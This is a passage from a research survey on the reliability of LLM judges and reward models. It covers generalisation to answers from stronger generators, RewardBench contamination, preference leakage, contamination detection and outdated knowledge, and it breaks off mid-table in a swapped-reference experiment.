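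The next table gives all the DeepScaleR results in percentage points. The last two columns are QuestionGen for the weak-trained and the strong-trained judge.

| Judge | Future-Proof | Refresh-Advantage | Back-Compatibility | Compatibility-Shift | QuestionGen, weak | QuestionGen, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | −4.2 | +0.3 | −1.9 | +1.9 | −2.1 | −4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | −1.3 | −4.5 | −2.8 |
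| Llama-3.1-8B, both | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 | −4.9 | −5.9 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | −1.3 | −2.1 | +0.6 |
| Ministral-8B, DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −4.6 | −5.5 |
| Ministral-8B, both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −2.0 | −4.7 | −6.4 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −1.9 | −4.7 | −2.4 |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −3.4 | −8.0 | −9.4 |
| Mistral-24B, both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −2.6 | −5.5 | −10.2 |

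### Why accuracy falls on stronger models' answers

Every FutureProof value on DeepScaleR is negative, with an average of −3.6. The six values on MMLU-Pro are also negative, but the largest drop is 1.8 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that current training methods do not produce judges that generalise reliably to more capable models. They suggest that the effect is smaller on MMLU-Pro because its questions depend more on knowledge than on long reasoning.

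With 2,500 pairs in each split, the difference between two splits has a margin of error of nearly 3 points. Seven of the nine DeepScaleR drops exceed that, but none of the MMLU-Pro drops do. The consistent direction of the changes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the judges share test material. If one strong test set happened to be harder than its weak counterpart, every judge tested on both would show a drop.

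The untrained models' scores suggest that the strong sets were harder. Before any judge training, the three base models scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on strong responses than on weak ones. Their average drop of 3.5 points was almost the same as that of the trained judges. Averaged over the nine judges, training on weak responses raised accuracy by 19.4 points on weak test pairs and 19.3 points on strong ones, so what the judges learned from weak models' answers carried over almost completely. Some of this may have been simply learning to ignore the order of the responses, which raises consistent accuracy whichever model wrote them. The untrained models' scores were not far above the 25% expected from random guessing, so they are only a rough guide to difficulty.

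Difficulty is only part of the explanation, however. Eight of the nine judges trained on strong responses did better on strong responses than on weak ones, which would not happen if strong responses were simply harder for every judge. Training on a group of generators therefore gives a judge some advantage specific to that group, in addition to the general improvement.

How the pairs were built may explain part of the difference in difficulty. Singh and colleagues dropped a question for a given generator if the generator's 20 attempts were all correct or all incorrect, because a pair needs one correct and one incorrect answer. The strong set therefore excludes questions that every strong model always solves, and the weak set excludes those that every weak model always fails. This pushes the strong set towards harder questions, even though both sets start from the same collection.

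*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by studying prompted judges. The study used 14 open models and GPT-4o both to generate solutions and to judge them, accepting or rejecting one solution at a time. It measured error detection only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. The judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern in mathematics, knowledge questions and natural-language reasoning. None of them had been trained to judge using a particular generator's responses, so outdated judge training cannot be the cause.

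The reason seems to be that weak models contradict themselves or make other visible mistakes, while a strong model more often makes one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasons consistently from it. When Zhou and colleagues had a separate model look for surface-level errors, it found fewer of them in the solutions of stronger generators. On harder questions, judges rejected more correct solutions, but their detection of wrong ones did not change consistently. The judges often solved the problem themselves for comparison, and on hard problems 39% of their wrongful rejections involved a mistake in the judge's own solution.

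Missed errors can distort a comparison between models. Suppose an old model solves 30% of problems and a new one 60%, and a judge accepts 90% of the correct solutions from each. If it rejects 68% of the old model's errors but only 17% of the new model's, it will accept 49% of the old model's solutions and 87% of the new model's. The measured difference will be 38 points, when the real one is 30. Pairwise comparison is less prone to this distortion because the judge sees a correct solution next to the wrong one. This may be why the drops on DeepScaleR were only a few points.

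Outdated training data can cause another problem for reward models that score individual steps. A common way to label a step automatically is to check whether a model can reach the right answer from it. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) points out that a reward model trained on a weak generator's data may give a low score to a step from which that generator fails. A sound but difficult step would then score poorly. Such reward models still helped to choose among a stronger model's solutions, but with smaller gains.

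### What the training recipe changes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced smaller gaps than DPO on most metrics. Averaged over both training groups and all three base models, the loss on unseen questions was 2.5 points with SFT, 5.8 with DPO and 6.3 with both. The gain from retraining on strong responses was 1.1 points with SFT, 5.2 with DPO and 5.8 with both. FutureProof shows no such regular pattern, as the drop was larger with DPO than with SFT for Llama and Mistral but smaller for Ministral.

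In most cases, the SFT judges had smaller gaps because they were less accurate to begin with. When the responses became stronger, Mistral-24B fell by only 0.9 points with SFT, to 46.6%, while with DPO it fell by 3.2 points, to 65.4%. Llama was the exception. It was less accurate with DPO alone than with SFT, and it reached 55.3% on strong responses only when trained with both objectives.

One likely reason for the difference is that much of the text an SFT judge learns to imitate would be similar whichever response was better, while DPO puts more weight on what distinguishes a good verdict from a bad one. DPO therefore teaches the judge more about correctness, but also more about the particular questions and generators in the training data.

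A DPO-trained model can also be used as an implicit reward model, which scores a response by the probability it assigns to it. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, implicit reward models generalise worse than ordinary ones to another model's responses, with accuracy drops of up to 7%. The judges from Singh's team write out verdicts instead, so this result may not apply to them.

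### Retraining on newer answers

Retraining judges on strong responses improved their accuracy on such responses in every case, by 4.1 points on average. Ministral-8B with both objectives gained the most, 7.6 points. Singh and colleagues attribute the largest gain to Mistral-24B with DPO in their text, but their table shows that judge gaining 4.4 points. On MMLU-Pro, the gains ranged from 1.3 to 4.4 points.

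The loss of accuracy on old responses was smaller. On DeepScaleR, the retrained judges were on average 1.1 points less accurate on these responses than judges trained on weak responses, and on MMLU-Pro they were usually about as good or slightly better. Singh and colleagues write in their abstract that DPO-trained judges consistently improve on older responses, but Mistral-24B with DPO lost 2.3 points. If the DeepScaleR averages are taken at face value, retraining improves overall accuracy unless almost four fifths or more of the responses to be judged come from the older, weaker models.

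A developer can also train an existing judge further on new responses, which is called continual training. Because of limited computing power, Singh and colleagues tried this only with DPO. They gave each weak-trained judge one pass through the strong data, about 1,000 training steps, whereas a judge trained from scratch had three passes and 2,800 steps. The table shows accuracy on strong responses to unseen DeepScaleR questions.

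| Judge | Trained on weak only | Weak, then strong | Trained on strong only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

Continual training improved Llama by 3.3 points, improved Mistral slightly and made no difference to Ministral. Training from scratch on strong responses was about 4 points better than continual training for all three. These results are less favourable to continual training than the study's text, where that advantage approaches zero for Ministral and Mistral.

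FutureProof looks more favourable, because it can improve when accuracy on weak responses falls. For Mistral it rose from −3.2 to −0.8, but only 0.7 points of that 2.4-point improvement came from better judgements of strong responses. The other 1.7 came from worse judgements of weak ones. The outcome also depended on a DPO setting that controls how closely the judge stays to its starting point. With the looser of the two settings tested, Ministral and Mistral ended up less accurate on strong responses than before the extra training. Continual training recovered only part of the benefit of starting again, but it had one training pass against three, so the experiment does not show that it is inherently worse.

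Replacing or retraining a judge has another drawback, which accuracy does not capture. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that changing the judge can change a score even when the responses stay the same. If a firm judged last year's model with the old judge and this year's with the new one, part of the apparent progress may come from the change of judge. Running the new judge on last year's responses would show how much.

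### Seen and unseen questions

Judges did worse on unseen questions than on seen ones in 17 of 18 comparisons on DeepScaleR and in all 12 on MMLU-Pro. The average drop was 4.9 points on DeepScaleR and 2.8 on MMLU-Pro. Unlike the drop on strong responses, this gap mostly appeared during training. On DeepScaleR, the untrained models' scores on the two sets of questions were within 0.5 points of each other in four of six comparisons and differed by 0.3 points on average, so the unseen questions were about as hard as the seen ones.

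The responses were new in both cases, so the judges could not have remembered them. A simple explanation for the advantage on seen questions is that the judges had learned some of the answers. A judge that has learned that the answer to a problem is 42 can choose the response that ends in 42 without checking the argument. This would also explain why the advantage largely survived a change of generators. Judges were 4.9 points more accurate on seen questions than on unseen ones when the responses came from the group of generators they had trained on, and 3.4 points more accurate when the responses came from the other group. The rest might come from the judges having learned which mistakes particular generators make on particular problems.

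The most accurate judge in the study, Mistral-24B trained with both objectives on strong responses, scored 81.3% on seen questions and 71.1% on unseen ones. A developer who tested it on its training questions, with freshly sampled responses, would overstate its accuracy on other questions of the same kind by about 10 points.

Both sets of questions come from the same collection, so QuestionGen measures how far a judge depends on particular questions, but not how it copes with a change of subject or level. In *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) study a move from school and university problems to Olympiad problems, using reward models that check solutions step by step. The models must find the first wrong step, and their score is an F1 that balances results on flawed and correct solutions. One model, Skywork-PRM-7B,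 fell from 53.6 on the MATH collection to 22.9 on OlympiadBench. GPT-4o, as a prompted judge, fell only from 63.6 to 51.4, so the harder problems alone leave much of Skywork's drop unexplained. But another trained model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, fell by about as much as GPT-4o, from 62.6 to 50.7.

The proposed remedy is to find similar solved problems and steps and put them in the model's prompt. This raised the model's average F1 over four collections from 59.9 to 65.8. The largest gain was 9 points on GSM8K, whose school-level problems are already covered by the usual training sets. The gain on OlympiadBench was 4.4 points. Worked examples seem to help in general, but there is no sign in these results that they help most on unfamiliar questions.

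Whether new questions or new responses lower accuracy more depends on what is new about them. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a reward model that compares summaries. Its accuracy was 72.3% in English. Accuracy averaged 70.3% when they translated only the source texts into French, Spanish or German, and 65.7% when they translated only the summaries. (The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* attributes this last figure to random changes of words, but it comes from the translation test.) In a separate test, even random source texts lowered accuracy less than expected, which suggests that the reward model's judgement of a summary often depended little on the source text. A model with this flaw will cope well with new questions because it makes little use of the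 question.

LeVine and colleagues also found that the model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence as the responses moved slightly away from the training data. A user who watched only the confidence would therefore have underestimated the drop in accuracy.

### Stronger is not the same as newer

Singh and colleagues' experiment is meant to imitate the passage of time, but its two groups of generators differ in ability and only partly in age. The researchers describe the strong group, which represents the future, as recent or larger models, and the weak group, which represents the past, as smaller or older ones. A large model can therefore be in the strong group even if it is older than a small model in the weak group. For example, Ministral-8B, a weak generator, came out in October 2024, a month after Qwen2.5, whose models supplied some of the strong responses.

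The age and ability of the model that wrote an answer could affect a judge in different ways. The work on prompted judges showed that more capable models make errors that are harder to find, which would be true whatever their release date. Newer models may write differently, for example with longer reasoning or another layout, even if they solve no more problems. To isolate age, an experiment would need old and new models with similar pass rates. If the judge did worse on the new ones, ability could not be the reason.

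Yang and colleagues do study actual releases, but as judges rather than as generators. They compare MiniMax's models from version M2 to M2.7, and Qwen3 models of different sizes, while keeping the responses fixed. This shows what happens when a developer upgrades the judge. To measure how long a judge stays reliable, a study would need to keep the judge fixed and test it on responses from newer models.

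The generators also cover a limited range of ability, as even the strong ones failed at least half of the DeepScaleR problems. A model that solved nearly all of them would leave few wrong responses to build pairs from, and those would probably be the hardest to recognise. The drop of 3.6 points is therefore a poor guide to how the same judges would do on answers from much more capable models.

"Unseen" here means only that a question was not in the judge's fine-tuning data. DeepScaleR draws on past competitions and MMLU-Pro on existing exams, so the base models' pretraining data may include many of the questions and their answers. The comparison between seen and unseen questions is still fair, because the models did about equally well on both before fine-tuning. But if pretraining supplied some of the answers, both scores would be higher than on questions written after the training cutoff,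 and the gap between them would understate how far a judge's score would fall on a newly written test set.

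## How does contamination distort a judge's measured accuracy?

Contamination raises a judge's score only if the memorised material helps it reach the trusted verdict, and that depends on exactly what was in the training data. For example, a question might ask how many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by 6. Response A correctly answers 16, and response B answers 17.

### What the judge could remember

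If the training data contained only the question, the judge still has to solve the problem or check the two solutions, so we would expect little gain in measured accuracy.

If a judge's training data contained a question and its answer, say 16, the judge can recall 16 and choose the response that ends in it without following either solution. This also works for any new pair of responses to the same question, if only one ends in 16. It doesn't help when both responses end in 16 and the verdict depends on their reasoning, or when the task has no single right answer, such as writing a poem.

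If the judge's training data contained the labelled pair, the judge can recall which answer won without understanding the question. It will then repeat any mistakes in the trusted verdicts. If a test set's makers mislabelled 5% of the pairs, a judge that was always right would score 95%, while one that had memorised every verdict would score 100%.

A judge can score higher without having memorised any test items if the trusted verdicts came from a related model, such as the one that labelled the judge's training data. If both models favour longer solutions, for example, that shared preference can raise the judge's measured accuracy. Deleting suspect items does not remove this effect, because a shared preference can raise the score across the whole test set, while memorisation raises it only on the memorised items.

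### How a worse judge can rank first

Let e be the share of test items that the judge has been exposed to, m its accuracy on those items and n its accuracy on the rest. Then

measured accuracy = e · m + (1 − e) · n.

Suppose a judge has already seen 20% of the test items and gets 95% of those right, but only 70% of the others. Its measured accuracy is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 70 = 75%, which is 0.2 × (95 − 70) = 5 points higher than it would be without exposure. A second judge has seen none of the items and scores 73%. The first judge scores 2 points higher on this test, although it would score 3 points lower on new items. With these accuracies, the first judge would rank higher if it had seen just over 12% of the items.

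This assumes that the exposed items are as hard as the rest. If they are easier, part of the gap between 95% and 70% is due to difficulty rather than memory.

Much smaller effects can matter when the leading judges have similar scores. RewardBench, a public test set for reward models, has about 3,000 items, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared leading reward models on it in October 2024, and the top four scored between 93.3% and 94.1%. At that level, exposure can raise accuracy on the exposed items only from about 93% to 100%. Exposure to 10% of the items could still add 0.7 points to a model's overall score, nearly the 0.8-point gap between first and fourth place.

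### The overlap between RewardBench and Skywork's training data

The best-documented case of contamination in a judge test set centres on one of those four models. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained two reward models on about 80,000 preference pairs from public sources, and the larger one reached first place on RewardBench. RewardBench's maintainers then told them that about 5,000 prompts from one source, Magpie Ultra, might overlap with the test set.

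The copying seems to have been accidental. Magpie Ultra is a synthetic dataset, made by giving Llama-3.1-405B only the marker that opens a user's turn and having it write a plausible user query and then answers to it. The RewardBench team suspects that Llama's training data included the test prompts and that the model reproduced them. RewardBench itself includes prompts from older test sets such as LLMBar, some of whose prompts come from popular training sets such as Alpaca. A prompt can therefore pass from a training set into a test set, and from there through a model's weights into a new training set.

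The maintainers' script searches for sequences of 7 to 13 words that appear in both a training prompt and a test prompt. Liu and colleagues ran it on their own data, before and after removing the matching Magpie Ultra pairs, and on two other popular training sets.

| Training data | Training prompts that match RewardBench | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
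| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork, before cleaning | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork, after cleaning | 445 | 460 |

The cleaning removed 92% of the matching training prompts, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell by only a third. About 15% of RewardBench prompts still matched something in Skywork's other sources. Liu and colleagues consider these matches scattered and probably harmless.

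Liu and colleagues then retrained both reward models on the cleaned data. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 92.5% to 93.1%, and the 27-billion-parameter model's rose from 93.8% to 94.3%. Both improved on safety and reasoning. On Chat Hard, the category that contains LLMBar, the smaller model gained 1.1 points and the larger one lost 1.5. A run without any matching pairs gave nearly the same results. The researchers suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflict with RewardBench's.

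That explanation is plausible, because only the prompts had leaked. The responses in the Magpie Ultra pairs came from Llama, and another reward model, ArmoRM, had picked the better one in each pair. The Skywork models were therefore trained on ArmoRM's preferences for RewardBench's prompts. But gains of about half a point may also be due to chance or to the retraining procedure, which used a validation set to decide when to stop. The smaller model also started from Llama-3.1-8B, so cleaning the preference data could not undo any exposure to the test prompts in Meta's training data.

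Leaked verdicts would be a more serious problem, and they are a risk when a test set reuses public labels. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang et al., 2025) tests reward models on human labels from two public collections, HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF. The training mixture Preference 700K draws on both collections, so a reward model trained on it may have learned from the same labels used to test it, unless developers kept strictly to the official training portions.

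### Can a judge memorise a verdict on responses it has not seen?

The RewardBench maintainers also found 42 overlapping prompts in HelpSteer2-Preference, a set of human preferences that Wang and colleagues had used to train their own reward model. Prompts counted as overlapping if they shared a single run of seven words. This overcounts, because two prompts may both begin by asking the model to act as a novelist and then ask for different things. Even with such false matches, the overlap covered only 0.42% of the training prompts and 1.4% of RewardBench. When Wang and colleagues retrained the model without those prompts, its score fell from 93.7% to 93.3%.

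They argue that such overlap is harmless in any case because different models wrote the responses in the two datasets, so the reward model cannot have memorised the reward for a RewardBench response. This rules out literal recall of a verdict, but the model could still remember the answer to the question, which is enough to judge a new pair of responses. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, judges were about 5 points more accurate on mathematics questions from their training data, even though the responses were new.

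The two results are compatible. The HelpSteer2 prompts come from conversations that people had with ChatGPT, and a request to write like a novelist has no single answer to memorise. Singh and colleagues used problems with one correct answer and trained their judges on written explanations, which would often include that answer. The argument that a judge cannot memorise a verdict is therefore convincing for open-ended requests but weak for mathematics.

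Neither retraining experiment could have detected an effect of the size Singh and colleagues found. If exposure to a question adds 5 points to accuracy on that question, exposure to 1.4% of RewardBench adds 0.07 points to the total. The Skywork cleaning removed all matches for about 7% of the test prompts, which at the same rate should lower the score by about 0.35 points. Other effects of retraining could easily hide a change that small. Comparing accuracy on matched and unmatched prompts would be more sensitive than comparing overall scores.

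The closest evidence on leaked labels comes from search. *How Train-Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval* (2022) compared five document-ranking models trained with and without leaked relevance data. Leakage widened the gap between the relevant and irrelevant documents that the models had seen, by 6.4 ranks for one model on one collection. It did so mostly by pushing irrelevant documents down. In monoT5, these fell by 2 ranks, while relevant ones rose by only 0.3. The researchers concluded that the models memorised but that this made little difference. Today's LLM judges are much larger, though, and larger models tend to memorise more.

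### Flaws in RewardBench's labels

A reward model can also score too highly on RewardBench without having seen any of it. Wang and colleagues' best model beat Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model in every category except Chat Hard, where it scored 85.7% to Skywork's 91.4%. They divided Chat Hard by the source of its trusted verdicts.

| Chat Hard subset | Source of verdicts, according to Wang and colleagues | HelpSteer2 model | Skywork model |
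|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Manual | People | 76.1 | 78.3 |
| LLMBar, Neighbor | People | 88.8 | 89.6 |
| LLMBar, Natural | People | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| LLMBar, GPTInst | GPT-4 | 87.0 | 97.8 |
| LLMBar, GPTOut | GPT-4 | 72.3 | 91.5 |
| MT-Bench, hard | GPT-4 | 75.7 | 86.5 |

Skywork and the HelpSteer2 model were within 2.2 points of each other on the subsets with human verdicts, but Skywork led by 11 to 19 points on the subsets with GPT-4 verdicts. Skywork's training data included 8,504 pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset that GPT-4 had labelled, while the HelpSteer2 model had learned from human preferences.

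More relevant training could also explain the Skywork model's lead on the two LLMBar subsets, because OffsetBias contains well-written responses with deliberate errors, much like the misleading responses in LLMBar. This does not explain its lead on MT-Bench, but that subset has only 37 pairs, and the lead is four verdicts.

Developers' choices can also inflate a score. Wang and colleagues tested several saved versions of each reward model on RewardBench and reported the highest-scoring one. Liu and colleagues, who reached 96.8% after further filtering of their data, say this may reflect overfitting. Choosing among models by their test scores favours those that happen to suit the test set, even if no test item enters the training data.

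RewardBench's mathematics items have a cruder flaw. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that the correct responses put their final answer in a LaTeX box, while the incorrect ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model that prefers boxed answers could get these items right without checking the mathematics. By 2025 the top models scored above 95%, and it was no longer clear how much of that was skill.

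### Preference leakage

A judge can also score a model too highly when that model was trained on data from the judge itself or from a related model. Li and colleagues measured this bias, called preference leakage.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote responses to the same 30,000 prompts. Separate copies of two small "student" models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, were then fine-tuned on each set of responses. Both students started from versions without instruction training, so that they would not already carry another model's style. The three large models then judged the students against one another on 1,305 questions from two public test sets, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

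To measure the bias, let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i, and let M(i) be the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j). For two models i and j,

leakage score = ½ · [(W(i, i) − M(i)) / M(i) + (W(j, j) − M(j)) / M(j)].

Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the average of 50%. If there are no ties, Gemini's figure for its own student is also 20% above that student's average, so the leakage score is 20%. The table shows the scores averaged over both sets of questions.

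| Models compared | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both of the large effects involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama nearly agreed on the students' win rates. Perhaps neither is biased, or perhaps both favour the same student to the same extent. The score cannot distinguish these cases, because it compares the two judges with each other, not with human verdicts.

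Li and colleagues varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The leakage score was 23.6% when the judge had written the data itself, and 19.3% or 22.3% when a model trained on the judge's outputs had written it. The score was 8.9% when the judge was a closely related model, such as GPT-4 Turbo judging GPT-4o's student, and 2.8% for older related models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the large models only chose between existing responses and the students learned from those choices by DPO, the score was 5.2%. The leakage score also rose steadily with the share of synthetic text in the training data, with no safe threshold.

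The judges did not seem to recognise their own students' responses. When asked whether a response came from their student, they were right 41% to 53% of the time. The responses did differ detectably, since a small classifier could tell the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy. Having another model rewrite the responses to remove their style roughly halved the score for GPT-4o and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting had a similar effect, lowering it to 9.8%.

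In a smaller analysis that did use human verdicts, Li and colleagues collected pairs in which one response came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs, such as Vicuna. GPT-4's rate of wrongly preferring that response was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting it. Telling the judge about the problem did not help, but adjusting its scores with a separate calibration set reduced the difference to 7.3 points. The analysis had no unrelated judge for comparison, so some of the 17.8 points could come from a preference for Vicuna's style that other judges share.

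The distortion can be much larger when the judge is part of the system under test. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) used Umbrela, an LLM judge of relevance, to re-rank results from search systems in a 2024 competition. Human assessors agreed that this improved the results. But when Umbrela also did the scoring, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 under human labels.

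### How developers look for contamination

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test items. This works very well for exact copies when the training set is open. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes a search tool that its developers tested on 360 passages from three open text collections. The tool found the source document for 357 passages and duplicates of the same text for the other three.

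Searches for exact wording miss paraphrases and translations. "How many multiples of 6 lie between 1 and 99?" has the same answer as the question at the start of this section but shares no run of seven words with it. Searching for shorter runs would catch more paraphrases but also produce more false matches like the novelist prompts. For most commercial judges, nobody outside the company that makes them can search the training data.

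Perplexity checks don't need the training data. They measure how well a model predicts a text, token by token. If the model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N).

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2 on that text. If each probability is one tenth, the perplexity is 10. Text that a model has seen many times tends to have unusually low perplexity. But formulaic text is also easy to predict, so testers need to compare it with similar text that the model cannot have seen. They also need the token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold.

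Where only the output is available, testers can give the model the beginning of a text and see whether it continues word for word. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this with the first 150 words of each student essay from two public collections, and none of the 22 combinations of judge and collection was flagged. This suggests that the judges had not memorised the essays verbatim, but a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. The probe also did not cover the human scores, which are what would inflate a judge's accuracy. The judges' scores had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.56 with the human ones, which is some indirect evidence against memorisation, since judges that had memorised the scores would have come much closer.

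Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, note that overlap and perplexity checks also can't establish whether two models are independent. They look at shared mistakes instead. If two models each fail 10% of the easy questions and their errors are independent, they should fail together on about 1%. If they fail together on 4%, the models are probably not independent. One of their measures counts these joint failures, giving more weight to easy questions, and another counts how often two models choose the same wrong option.

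Across 18 models from six families, both measures correlated with how readily a judge accepted another model's wrong answers, at about 0.5 on MMLU-Pro and 0.45 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. When several models voted on whether an answer was correct, giving less weight to the dependent models raised accuracy by 3.5 points over a simple majority vote. The method can therefore flag a related judge without access to anyone's training data. It does not show whether the connection comes from leaked test items, training on the same synthetic text or a common ancestor model.

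### Have judges memorised published human ratings?

Many studies check LLM judges against human ratings that have been online for years. SummEval, published in 2021, has ratings of 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) calls it a key reference for validating LLM judges, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) still used it to study 17 open models. Any recent model's pretraining data could include both the summaries and their ratings.

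Few studies have directly tested whether judges have memorised such ratings, and none seems to have been published for SummEval or the WMT translation ratings. Search researchers have given the risk the most attention. Their standard labels come from TREC, an evaluation programme. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) explains that these labels link each search topic to the documents a system should find. Dietz and colleagues warn that a model trained on the labels can create an illusion of quality, and they recommend checking judges against fresh labels for new topics. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) uses TREC labels and lists possible exposure to them as a limitation, but does not measure it.

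Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, had another model shorten, expand or otherwise rewrite TREC passages to test the judges on text that was unlikely to be in their training data. The judges gave shorter versions lower relevance labels even when the meaning was unchanged. Memorisation of the original passages cannot fully explain this bias, but the result does not show whether the judges had memorised the original labels. Yu and colleagues leave a rigorous contamination audit to future work.

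The other results suggest that these judges had memorised little. The four models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, gave 45% to 67% of the passages a higher grade than the human assessors did. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.09 and 0.24. Larger models may have memorised more.

A more direct test would give a judge the TREC topic number and the document's identifier, without the text of either, and ask for the label. If its answers beat the best guess from label frequencies alone, it must be drawing on memory. But a judge that fails this test could still be contaminated, because it might need to see the text to recall the label.

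## What happens when the correct answer is newer than the judge's knowledge?

Contamination raises a judge's score by letting it recall memorised answers, but this helps only while those answers stay correct. When the facts change, a judge that relies on memory may reject a correct response or accept an outdated one.

### Ignorance and outdated beliefs

A judge may have learned an answer that is now outdated, or no answer at all. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) presents a test set on Vietnam's administrative reform, which offers an example of each. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 and redrew almost all of its wards. A judge whose training data ends in 2024 may mark "34" as wrong because it learned that there were 63. But if a question asks which province contains a ward whose name did not exist before the reform, the judge has no old answer that could contradict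 the new one.

A later training cutoff does not always solve the problem. Phan and Nguyen tested 67 models and found knowledge of the reform in at least 20. Yet 14 of these named only the new province in at most 11% of their answers to plain questions about old addresses. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes the same pattern in four open models. Their weights contain both the old and the new fact, but their default answer is sometimes the old one. Both studies tested models that answer questions, but a judge relies on the same kind of stored knowledge.

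An older way to measure the effect of the cutoff is to test how well a model predicts text. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, used 14 models to compress material from 2017 to 2023. The better a model predicts a text, the smaller the compressed file. LLaMA-65B compressed the 2017 to 2022 versions of Wikipedia articles to about 3.6% of their original size, but the 2023 versions only to 4.7%. All 14 models did worse on news and code from 2023 than on earlier material, but slightly better on scientific papers from 2023, perhaps because academic style changes little. A judge that predicts recent news badly might still grade answers about it well if it has a reference answer.

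### The swapped-reference experiment

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges follow a reference answer that contradicts their own knowledge. They took about 1,000 questions each from NaturalQuestions-Open, PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (science questions), plus 452 from FreshQA, whose maintainers recheck the answers every week. They then replaced the correct reference answers in several ways.

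| Swap | Source of the new reference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Another answer of the same type from the same collection | The number of University of California campuses changes from 10 to 126 |
| Plausible | A believable wrong answer written by GPT-5 | Iceland is made up of glaciers instead of volcanoes |
| Popularity | A very famous or an obscure person | Dwayne Johnson replaces John Hurt as the Elephant Man |
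| Judge's own belief | The judge's answer, where it differs from the reference | "Secularism" replaces "separationism" |

GPT-4o wrote a full-sentence answer to match each reference. Each question therefore had two references and two answers, which made four pairings with known verdicts.

| | Original answer | Swapped answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Original reference** | Correct | Incorrect |
| **Swapped reference** | Incorrect | Correct |

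For N questions, the accuracy with either reference is

accuracy = (number of right verdicts with that reference) / 2N,

and the measure of interest is

accuracy gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references.

A judge that only compared each answer with the reference would have a gap of zero. The thirteen judges were three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models, two of them trained to reason before answering. The table shows results, in percent, for seven of the judges on SciQ with random swaps. The last two columns split the swapped-reference results by answer.

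| Judge | Accuracy, original references | Accuracy, swapped references | Matching answers accepted | Contradictory answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 32.1 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 74.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 23.1 |
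| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 42.1 |

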